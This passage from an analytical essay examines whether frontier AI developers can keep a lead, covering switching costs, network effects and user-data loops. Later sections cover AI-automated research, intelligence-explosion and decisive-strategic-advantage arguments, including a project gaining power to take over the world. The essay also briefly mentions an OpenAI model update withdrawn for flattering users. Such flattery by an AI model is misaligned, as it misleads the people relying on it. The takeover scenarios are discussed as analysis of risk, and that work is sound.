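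Coming first instead of second therefore seems to bring a frontier company a moderate commercial gain, which it has to win again every few months. Falling out of the leading group would cost it much more, because it would have to sell at prices close to its running costs. So a company could have a strong reason to hurry even in a market that no one can win outright.

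## Do switching costs or network effects keep customers with the leader?

If a frontier developer's customers stayed when a rival offered something better, it would not have to compete for its profits again every few months. Switching costs and network effects could both keep customers from leaving, but by late 2026 neither was strong enough to stop businesses from adding a second AI supplier. But among the general public, OpenAI still had the largest following almost four years after it launched ChatGPT.

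### Bargains first, higher prices later

Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* surveys the economics of switching costs and network effects. It describes how suppliers commonly use introductory offers and price wars to compete for new customers, because they can charge those customers more once leaving is hard.

Suppose two suppliers offer equally good AI services, and switching between them costs a customer $300 in staff time. A customer that looks a year ahead will switch only if it saves more than $300 over 12 months. Its current supplier can therefore charge up to $25 a month more than the rival.

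The supplier may not keep that extra $300. Both suppliers know what a tied customer is worth, so each will offer up to $300 in discounts to win one. If they compete that hard, the initial discount cancels out the extra $300 the winner earns later. The supplier that gains is one that signed up its customers before anyone else was bidding for them, as OpenAI could in early 2023.

Now suppose the rival's model is worth $60 a month more to the customer at the same price. Switching would gain the customer $720 over a year, at a cost of $300. But if the customer expects its current supplier to catch up in three months, switching would gain it only $180, so it stays. The median model spends about seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, and over that time the better model would be worth less than $100 extra to this customer. Frequent changes of leader therefore give customers a reason to stay,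 which benefits their current supplier even if it doesn't have the best model.

### What moving involves

A program that uses a language model sends it text and gets text back, so changing models can be as simple as changing a name and an address in the code. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that intermediaries make switching even easier. The leading intermediary, OpenRouter, sells hundreds of models through a single interface and lets developers name a fallback model. A careful firm still has to retest its software, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. But the expense-management company Ramp calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "minimal" in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

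Customers that use more than the bare interface have more to move:

| What ties the customer | What moving involves | How a rival can weaken the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | Changing a few lines of code and retesting | Offer a compatible interface |
| Stored memory | Teaching a new assistant about one's projects and preferences | Import old chats or a summary of them |
| Workplace integrations | Reconnecting email, files and databases, and retraining staff | Sell through a cloud company the firm already uses |
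| Agent tools | Rewriting instructions and permissions, and retesting long tasks | Support the same tools |
| Long contracts | Waiting for the contract to end, or paying twice | Pay for the overlap |
| Defaults | Finding and installing an alternative | Buy the default position |

Nobody has good figures for most switching costs. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that payment records cannot show how much work it takes to move saved conversations, files and workflows. Contracts don't yet seem to keep customers with Anthropic, since many can leave with little or no notice.

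Defaults have proved valuable in search. A US court found in 2024 that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mainly to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. But a default favours whoever owns the phone, the browser or the office software. Google and Microsoft have this advantage whether or not their models are the best, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack it.

Agents could raise or lower switching costs. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 79% of the tokens customers sent in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent needs more setup than a chatbot, and a long task gives a new model more chances to go wrong. But software can choose a different model for each step, with no human habits to overcome.

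### Customers leave models faster than developers

Customers drop old models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models have a half-life of six weeks at Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models. Most of Vercel's AI traffic runs on models less than two months old.

A model's short life isn't necessarily bad for its developer, because customers may move to the developer's next model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that almost all its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any. Users later moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in much the same way.

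But customers on OpenRouter also move between developers. Anthropic's share of the tokens there peaked at 50% in early 2025, and by the middle of the year Google led with just over 40%. In late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap, fast coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The share of open-weight models rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Mozilla records that DeepSeek took first place by number of requests in August 2026, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

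OpenRouter data probably overstate how readily customers switch, since people choose the service partly because it makes changing models easy. Demirer and colleagues therefore also studied firms that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of these firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still used one model for over 90% of their usage, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on several.

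However, the Azure figures are weak evidence of whether firms stay loyal to a developer. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models often got both from the same developer.

Some customers stay for a reason other than switching costs. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that the first users whose problem a new model solves tend to keep using it, while later users move on to the next model. The study counts people as retained if they come back in any later month, even after a gap, so it would include some who now do most of their work elsewhere. If a16z is right, being first to solve a particular problem wins a lasting group of users, but one much smaller than the whole market.

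### Businesses add a supplier before they drop one

Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each AI company. The table combines figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, Axios's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026), and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

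| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| May 2026 | 39% | 41% |
| July 2026 | about 40% | almost 44% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares both rose by almost seven points between April and May, which is too much for one month of ordinary growth, so Ramp probably revised its data. The change before then is clear enough, with Anthropic gaining 20 points in six months and OpenAI losing fewer than four. Most of Anthropic's new customers therefore had not left OpenAI.

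Many businesses now pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI service, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. So at least 28.6% paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is half of those that paid for AI. In an earlier post, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that firms were testing a second supplier and would eventually choose one. If they were only testing, the overlap should shrink at some point, but it hasn't yet.

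A leader can also lose market share without losing any customers. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' annual spending on model APIs grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. If a supplier had started the year with half the market and kept all of that spending but won none of the growth, its share would have fallen to 21% by mid-year.

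OpenAI may have lost market share without losing many existing customers. Menlo, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) that OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's was 32%. Yet only 11% of the companies in Menlo's survey had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Switching costs protect a leader's existing sales, but in a market growing this fast, most of the money will come from work that no supplier has been given yet.

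Ramp's sample of more than 70,000 American organisations also leans towards technology companies, and its figures count a firm that spends $20 a month the same as one that spends a million. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, so the loyalty of these few firms matters far more than the average customer's.

Customers with large AI bills are probably the least tied to the leader. The cost of moving rises more slowly than the amount a firm spends, so a firm that spends more recovers that cost sooner. If moving costs $300,000 and a rival offers 20% off a bill of $1 million a month, the customer breaks even after six weeks. Drawing on reporting by The Information, *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) describes OpenAI using deep discounts to draw customers from Anthropic, including Replit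 and the software company Rippling, which moved its coding work.

New suppliers can also enter the market. The share of Ramp's business customers that pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company behind the Grok models, rose from about 4% to 6.3% in October.

Cheap open-weight models have so far taken a larger share of usage than of spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's service in August 2026 but received only 14% of the spending. The average closed-model token therefore cost about eight times as much as an open-model one. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds no visible sign that demand for cheaper Chinese models has drawn business customers away from OpenAI or Anthropic. In a survey that Mozilla published in September, half of developers used both open and closed models. Many firms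 seem to send routine work to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for the rest.

### Consumers who cancel, and those who stay

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses American credit and debit card records to follow people who pay for AI themselves. As of April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one major service, and nearly all of them paid $30 a month or less. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the company, were still paying a year later. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept about 45%, the highest share of the four companies in the study, and Anthropic about 30%. Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70% of their subscribers.

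New models also draw subscribers away from rivals. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which people switched to it or resubscribed rose by about 25% that month. Egan and colleagues estimate that a company would lose 46% of its subscribers if it raised its price by 10%. When customers are that sensitive to price, a standard economic formula puts the most profitable margin at about 1/4.6, or 22% of the price. Anthropic's overall gross margin of 85% therefore probably comes much more from businesses than from consumers.

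One-year retention figures can hide a core of loyal customers, however. After one month, 77% of OpenAI's new subscribers were still paying, and after a year about 45% were. If people had kept leaving at the first month's rate, only 4% would have remained after a year. Those who stayed past the first month left at an average rate of about 5% a month. Many people therefore try a subscription briefly, while those who find a use for it stay much longer. This may be why PNC Bank's customer data, described in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, led the bank to find that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier".

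People who cancel may not have gone to a rival. Card records don't include free accounts, so someone who stops paying for ChatGPT but uses the free version every day counts as a lost customer. The study is better evidence that companies have trouble getting consumers to pay than that consumers often switch assistants.

Egan and colleagues also find that fewer paying consumers now subscribe to several services, the reverse of the trend among Ramp's businesses. They think a second service has become less useful because each one now does more of what its rivals do. A person who pays $20 a month notices the cost of a second subscription more than a company whose engineers and sales staff want different tools.

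### Why a billion users add little value for one another

A product has a direct network effect when people benefit from others using it, as with the telephone. This can keep people on a worse product because their friends use it. Chatbots mostly lack this effect, since a chatbot answers a question just as well for its first user as for its billionth. Colleagues benefit from using the same assistant when they share documents and instructions in it, but that benefit doesn't extend beyond their company. When chips are scarce, more users can make the service worse because they compete for the same computers.

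Indirect network effects work through other products. Software companies wrote programs for Microsoft Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. An AI assistant could gain the same advantage from add-ons that connect it to calendars, shops or databases. This would tie customers to one supplier only if its add-ons didn't work with rival products, which is why Farrell and Klemperer make incompatibility a condition of lock-in.

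So far AI companies have mostly chosen compatibility. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A developer can write one connection and offer it to users of all three companies' products. A company with a dominant share might later find it profitable to close its system. That would be a much greater risk if its users had no good alternative, but they currently have several.

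### Does using a model make it better?

A third kind of network effect, learning from use, could be more important. Customers give a developer questions, corrections and examples of finished work, which it can use to train a better model, which attracts more customers. (AI that helps its developers with their own research is a different loop, and doesn't require any customers.)

In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright explain when such a loop protects a leader. The data must improve the product substantially, and more data must keep improving it. Rivals must also be unable to buy similar data or copy the improvement. Smart thermostats don't meet these conditions because a thermostat can learn a household's preferences in a few days, so a rival's product soon works just as well.

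Diminishing returns to data can shrink a leader's advantage. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time its developer collects ten times as much data. If a follower with 1 million examples has a model that fails 16% of the time, a leader with 10 million has one that fails 8% of the time, a gap of eight percentage points. Once the follower has 100 million examples and the leader has 1 billion, their models fail 4% and 2% of the time, so the gap is only two points even though the leader still has ten times the data.

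Hagiu and Wright also distinguish data that improves the product for everyone from data that improves it only for the user who supplied it. An assistant's memory of one user's projects is the second kind. It gives that user a reason to stay but doesn't attract anyone else, so it acts as a switching cost.

Data from users has improved language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from customers, and paid people to write and rank answers. They trained versions of GPT-3 on the results, and people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original, which had 175 billion parameters. This large gain took only a small amount of data, so a rival could afford to commission its own.

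Narrower products may benefit from user data for longer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Each new version needs fresh reactions to its own suggestions, which a company without users can't get.

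More user feedback doesn't always improve a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One of the changes in the update was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The total amount of use has not decided who has the best model. If it had, OpenAI's lead should have grown steadily after 2022. Anthropic, which only 7% of businesses on Ramp paid in March 2025, had the top model on Epoch AI's index by June 2026. DeepSeek had also rivalled OpenAI's first reasoning model with far fewer users. Followers can also gain some of the benefit of the leader's experience through distillation.

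The kind of use may matter more than the amount. Anthropic became popular with programmers early, and engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026. Long coding tasks also give unusually clear feedback, because the software either passes its tests or doesn't. This is the best commercial evidence I can find for a lasting feedback loop, but Anthropic may simply have trained its models well for coding. When xAI offered a fast, cheap coding model in 2025, programmers on OpenRouter made it their first choice over Anthropic's within weeks.

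The most valuable data is also the hardest to collect. Businesses don't want their code and documents to help a competitor, and Anthropic was criticized just for telling users of its Fable model that it would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson reports that Kharazian thinks such storage terms, along with the price, limited the model's adoption. A developer that insists on using its best customers' data to improve its models may lose some of those customers.

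### ChatGPT and other pioneers

Being early can help even without a network effect. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery name three sources of advantage: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and customers' switching costs. They also list advantages for followers, who can copy at lower cost, wait until they know what customers want, and attack a pioneer that has grown slow to change.

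Early studies found a large advantage for market pioneers, partly because their data left out companies that had failed. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis corrected for this in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993) by using records from the time to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was only 10%. Companies that led the market early in its growth had an average share of 28%, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Pampers, for instance, entered the disposable nappy market long after Chux.

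ChatGPT has done far better than a typical pioneer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. A monthly count includes more occasional users, since someone who opens an app once a month counts as a weekly user in only about one week in four. If half of Gemini's monthly users open it in a given week, OpenAI's weekly audience is about 2.4 times as large.

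ChatGPT's lead has survived several periods when a rival had the better model, so habit and a famous name must help it keep users. But the lead isn't obviously growing. Both audiences have grown by about half since a year earlier, when ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users. Google came late, but it could put Gemini in front of people who already used its phones, search engine and email. Golder and Tellis's 13-year average also suggests that four years is too soon to call the contest over.

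OpenAI's audience is worth less than its size suggests, since few consumers pay and OpenAI has lost first place among Ramp's business customers. OpenAI gained that audience by launching a popular product in 2022. A company that reaches the next breakthrough first can't expect to gain a similar one, because most potential users already have an assistant, and that assistant's maker will probably catch up within months.

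## Could AI that improves AI make a short lead permanent?

The evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from years in which people did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, the company with the best model can use it to do better research than its rivals and build an even better model. Leads that used to fade might then grow. This is the strongest reply to the market evidence, because it explains how a race could go for years without a lasting winner and then suddenly have one. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but followers were not taking longer to match the leaders' released models.

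### The runaway loop

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes the classic version of the argument, which goes back to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this version, a single project builds an AI that improves itself faster and faster, and this "intelligence explosion" gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. The length of the project's lead before the explosion hardly matters.

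In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers could set off a runaway loop of software improvements without any more chips.

Whether AI that improves AI keeps speeding up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of a company's software lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers will finish it in 80% of the time. After a doubling that took six months, the next two would take 4.8 and 3.8 months. But if each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two would take 7.5 and 9.4 months, and progress would slow down.

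Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past improvements in algorithms does not rule out the faster case. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds that the outcome depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how close software already is to the limits of efficiency.

None of this by itself makes a lead permanent. If two companies a few months apart both go through an intelligence explosion, they may still be a few months apart at the end.

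### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argues that one project could get far ahead of the others even without a sudden explosion in AI progress. It assumes that AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies advancing together. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would still gain the ability to take over the world.

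The argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks that at several points in the past three centuries, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the rest of the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough to do the same.

To build such a lead, a project would keep its discoveries secret while using everything others publish, so it would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Britain tried something similar with its early industrial technology and failed, but Kokotajlo expected a company to leak less than a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to make its own bomb.

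In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from published discoveries, which speed up both projects at once, the lead in time shrinks.

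Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, which gives the leader a three-year lead. Research then speeds up tenfold, mostly because of ideas that everyone can use, and the leader's secret ideas increase to 400. The rival now gains 1,000 ideas a year, so it can reach the leader's present level in less than five months.

The correction supports the view that leads will stay short, but it isn't conclusive. One commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. In the example, that lead grew by a third while the lead in time almost disappeared. The 400 ideas would matter to a state that could use its advantage within weeks, while a company that needs years of sales would care about the five months.

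Secrecy has also become more expensive than Kokotajlo assumed in the essay. He expected AI projects to survive for years without selling much, and pointed to DeepMind, which was losing around a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Anthropic spent almost ten times that on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and paid for most of it with revenue from customers. A government could replace that revenue, but few investors could for long.

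### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from RAND, asks when a lead would widen between two national economies or blocs. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that widens by itself until the follower cannot restore the balance. The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, and tracks how far the leader is ahead in three areas: the quality of its technology, how widely its economy uses AI, and its stock of hardware. Leaving aside the initial head start and any shortage of chips, the equations are:

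- yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap
- yearly change in the hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The λ terms measure how each gap affects its own growth. λx is negative if followers copy the leader's technology faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if better AI helps the leader develop better AI, which widens the gap. β measures how much the technology improves with wider use, ρ measures how much use grows as the technology improves, and μ measures how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware.

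If nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves in 4.6 years when λx is −0.15 a year and doubles in 6.9 years when λx is +0.1 a year. Because the gap is measured as a logarithm, halving it turns a fourfold advantage into a twofold one, and doubling it does the reverse.

A lead can also grow when λx and λz are both negative. Better technology leads to wider use, which further improves the technology. This loop is faster than copying whenever βρ > λxλz. If chips are scarce, use can grow only as fast as hardware, and the loop runs through income instead. In that case, if investment responds quickly, the lead grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ). The table applies both conditions to four of Sytsma's illustrative cases.

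| RAND's case | λx | Plenty of chips: βρ against λxλz | Scarce chips: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | shrinks |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | shrinks only if chips are scarce |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | grows |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | grows |

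In the stable-gap case, the lead would grow if the leader had all the chips it wanted. When chips are scarce, the lead shrinks, but so slowly that it eventually takes about 32 years to halve. Scarcity also slows the flywheel, so the lead doubles every four and a half years instead of every year.

The flywheel case works only if use improves quality very strongly. With its β of 0.9, a leader with 2.4 times its rival's deployment would pull ahead in technology by a factor of about 2.2 a year before any copying. ChatGPT's audience is, by a rough estimate, 2.4 times Gemini's, but OpenAI has not pulled away from Google at that rate. The comparison is loose because Sytsma's deployment gap covers a whole economy, of which chatbot users are only a small part, but no market evidence points to a β near 0.9.

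### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most of these terms. The leader began with a head start of three months to two years. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the two economies converged in 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62%, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years, a gap that would require it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, advances in technology sped up further advances.

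A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. A three-month lead can last if being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead, but without that effect even a two-year lead may not. This is the most useful result for the race argument, because it means the current length of a lead is a poor predictor of whether it will last.

The percentages are much less useful because they depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew it uniformly from between −0.30 and +0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive. Given the ranges for the other terms, a positive λx always makes the gap grow eventually, so all of those runs had to diverge.

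In the published counts, about 2,500 runs had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology lead reinforces itself, and accepts the rest of the model, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time. If they think the chance is 50%, the figure is 42%.

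In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

The upper limit of +0.50 is also hard to defend. Sytsma reaches it by assuming that only the leader automates its AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite copying. Sytsma calculates that the leader would then pull ahead by about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale. But the equation multiplies the existing gap by this number, which has a much stronger effect. A leader that starts 65% ahead and gains a steady 0.5 a year is 20 times as good after five years. Using 0.5 as λx makes it about 440 times as good.

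In the equations, research doesn't get harder as the leader advances, nor does copying get easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up were stronger across a wide gap, the lead would grow very large but not without limit, and warns against treating the results as forecasts. The report is best read as a list of conditions under which a lead would widen. The most important condition, a positive λx, depends on what AI is doing inside the leading companies.

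### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most on AI that improves AI. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

In mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic said that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as in 2024. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September and that daily output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

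Research also requires judgement about what to try next. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

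METR's estimate of the speedup is rough. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's main result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

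Other changes can speed up progress just as much. Epoch AI finds that the frontier began to advance 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and long before AI could lead research projects.

Anthropic was slightly more cautious, telling the public in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

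Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" in this way, although Anthropic still sells its models to almost anyone.

### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the progress

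If engineers produce 45 times as much code while models improve only twice as fast, something other than coding speed must be holding research back. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, partly explains this. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. If writing code takes half of a researcher's week, making it instant can at most double the pace of research. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

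Thomas Kwa argues that code output could not have risen eightfold if the other work were a strict bottleneck, because researchers who spent half their time on coding would at most have doubled their output. So they must be using code that is now easy to produce in place of other work, for instance by testing many ideas that they would once have rejected after some thought. This helps, but the extra ideas are probably worse on average.

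Faster work also brings diminishing returns. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, or about 40-fold if its staff were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. If each further doubling took the same multiple again, quadrupling progress would require people to work 25 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1,600 times as fast on Anthropic's figure. METR's finding that progress has already doubled is easier to reconcile with Redwood's guess.

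Computing power may be the hardest limit. Testing ideas in large experiments takes many chips, and training a new model from scratch takes months no matter how many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson accept both problems but think the loop could get around them, since better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. AI researchers could also choose their experiments better or run smaller ones.

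It is uncertain whether that would be enough. Small experiments can mislead, because some techniques work well only in large training runs. Anthropic is also so short of chips that it paid a premium for short-term computing deals, and chips running AI researchers can't serve customers at the same time. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates from a simple extrapolation that fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away. A chip shortage would slow self-improvement for everyone, but it would hurt followers more, since they have fewer chips.

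### If followers speed up too

Suppose the leader and a follower both gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the leader is five months, or about six points, ahead. Then suppose AI doubles the leader's pace. For each date, the table shows how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level on that date if it kept the pace it had by then.

| What the follower gets | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Point gap after two years |
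|---|---|---|---|
| The same speed-up, five months later | 5 months | 5 months | 12 |
| Half the speed-up, at once | 7 months | 11 months | 20 |
| No speed-up | 17 months | 29 months | 34 |

A follower that gets the same speed-up from AI five months later stays five months behind, although the difference in capability doubles. The lag reaches years only if the follower gets little or none of the speed-up.

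So far the followers seem to be getting the speed-up too. METR's estimate implies that the acceleration began around October 2025. A follower with no speed-up would have fallen well over a year behind by autumn 2026, but the best Chinese models were still only months behind in public scores, and the lag had shrunk since the spring. METR's estimate for all developers is lower, at 1.4 times the earlier pace. Even at that pace, a follower that started five months behind and got no speed-up would have been almost ten months behind after a year.

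METR says the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up, since it trailed OpenAI for most of 2025.

The speed-up spreads because developers sell the models that produce it. OpenAI and Google have their own models that can write code and run experiments. Smaller developers can rent a frontier model on the day of its release, or download a slightly older one. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, likewise describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it.

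A leader could keep its best AI system for research to itself, and Anthropic already has stronger models than it sells. Withholding the system would move the follower from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. The effect would have to be large, though, because a follower with an older model still gets the speed-up that model provides.

Hardware is a better reason to doubt that followers will keep up. In a post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's efficient methods could close a gap in capability without closing the gap in data centres. If AI systems do most of the research, the number of chips determines how many of them a country or company can run. With its much larger stock of chips, the United States would be able to run far more copies of the same model than China. No leading American company has a comparable advantage in chips over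 the others.

### Signs that leads are starting to widen

The clearest sign would be a lag that grows in months over several generations of models. A growing gap in score points wouldn't be enough, because that also happens when everyone speeds up equally. In the table's worst case, the lag grows by a year every year, which would show up in public scores fairly soon. If the lag stays at five months while the pace of progress doubles again, that would be good evidence that followers share the speed-up.

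Lags between released models would also become a poor guide to the size of the lead if the leaders began to use their best models for a year before selling them, or stopped selling them to other AI developers. Assessments like METR's at several companies would then be more useful. A doubling of pace at one company alone would be a warning that it might be pulling ahead, but not if OpenAI, Google and Moonshot had all doubled their pace.

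Knowing how much research each improvement takes would also help. The loop can run away only if the supply of AI research grows faster than the problems get harder. If AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26% to 80% and the pace of progress hardly changed, the loop would look weak.

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use spreads, how much of their AI income leaders reinvest in hardware, and how much that use improves the technology. The RAND simulations also suggest that if countries wait for proof before acting, they will often act too late. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research, starting only once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of those with it. These results may overstate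 what the follower could achieve, since a country with a fifth of its rival's income may have no means of cutting off that rival's chips.

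## Would a national lead in AI bring lasting power over rivals?

A state could gain power from an AI lead that earned its companies very little. Even if American and Chinese companies sold equally good models at cost, a government with a better unreleased system could use it to break into its rival's networks or design weapons.

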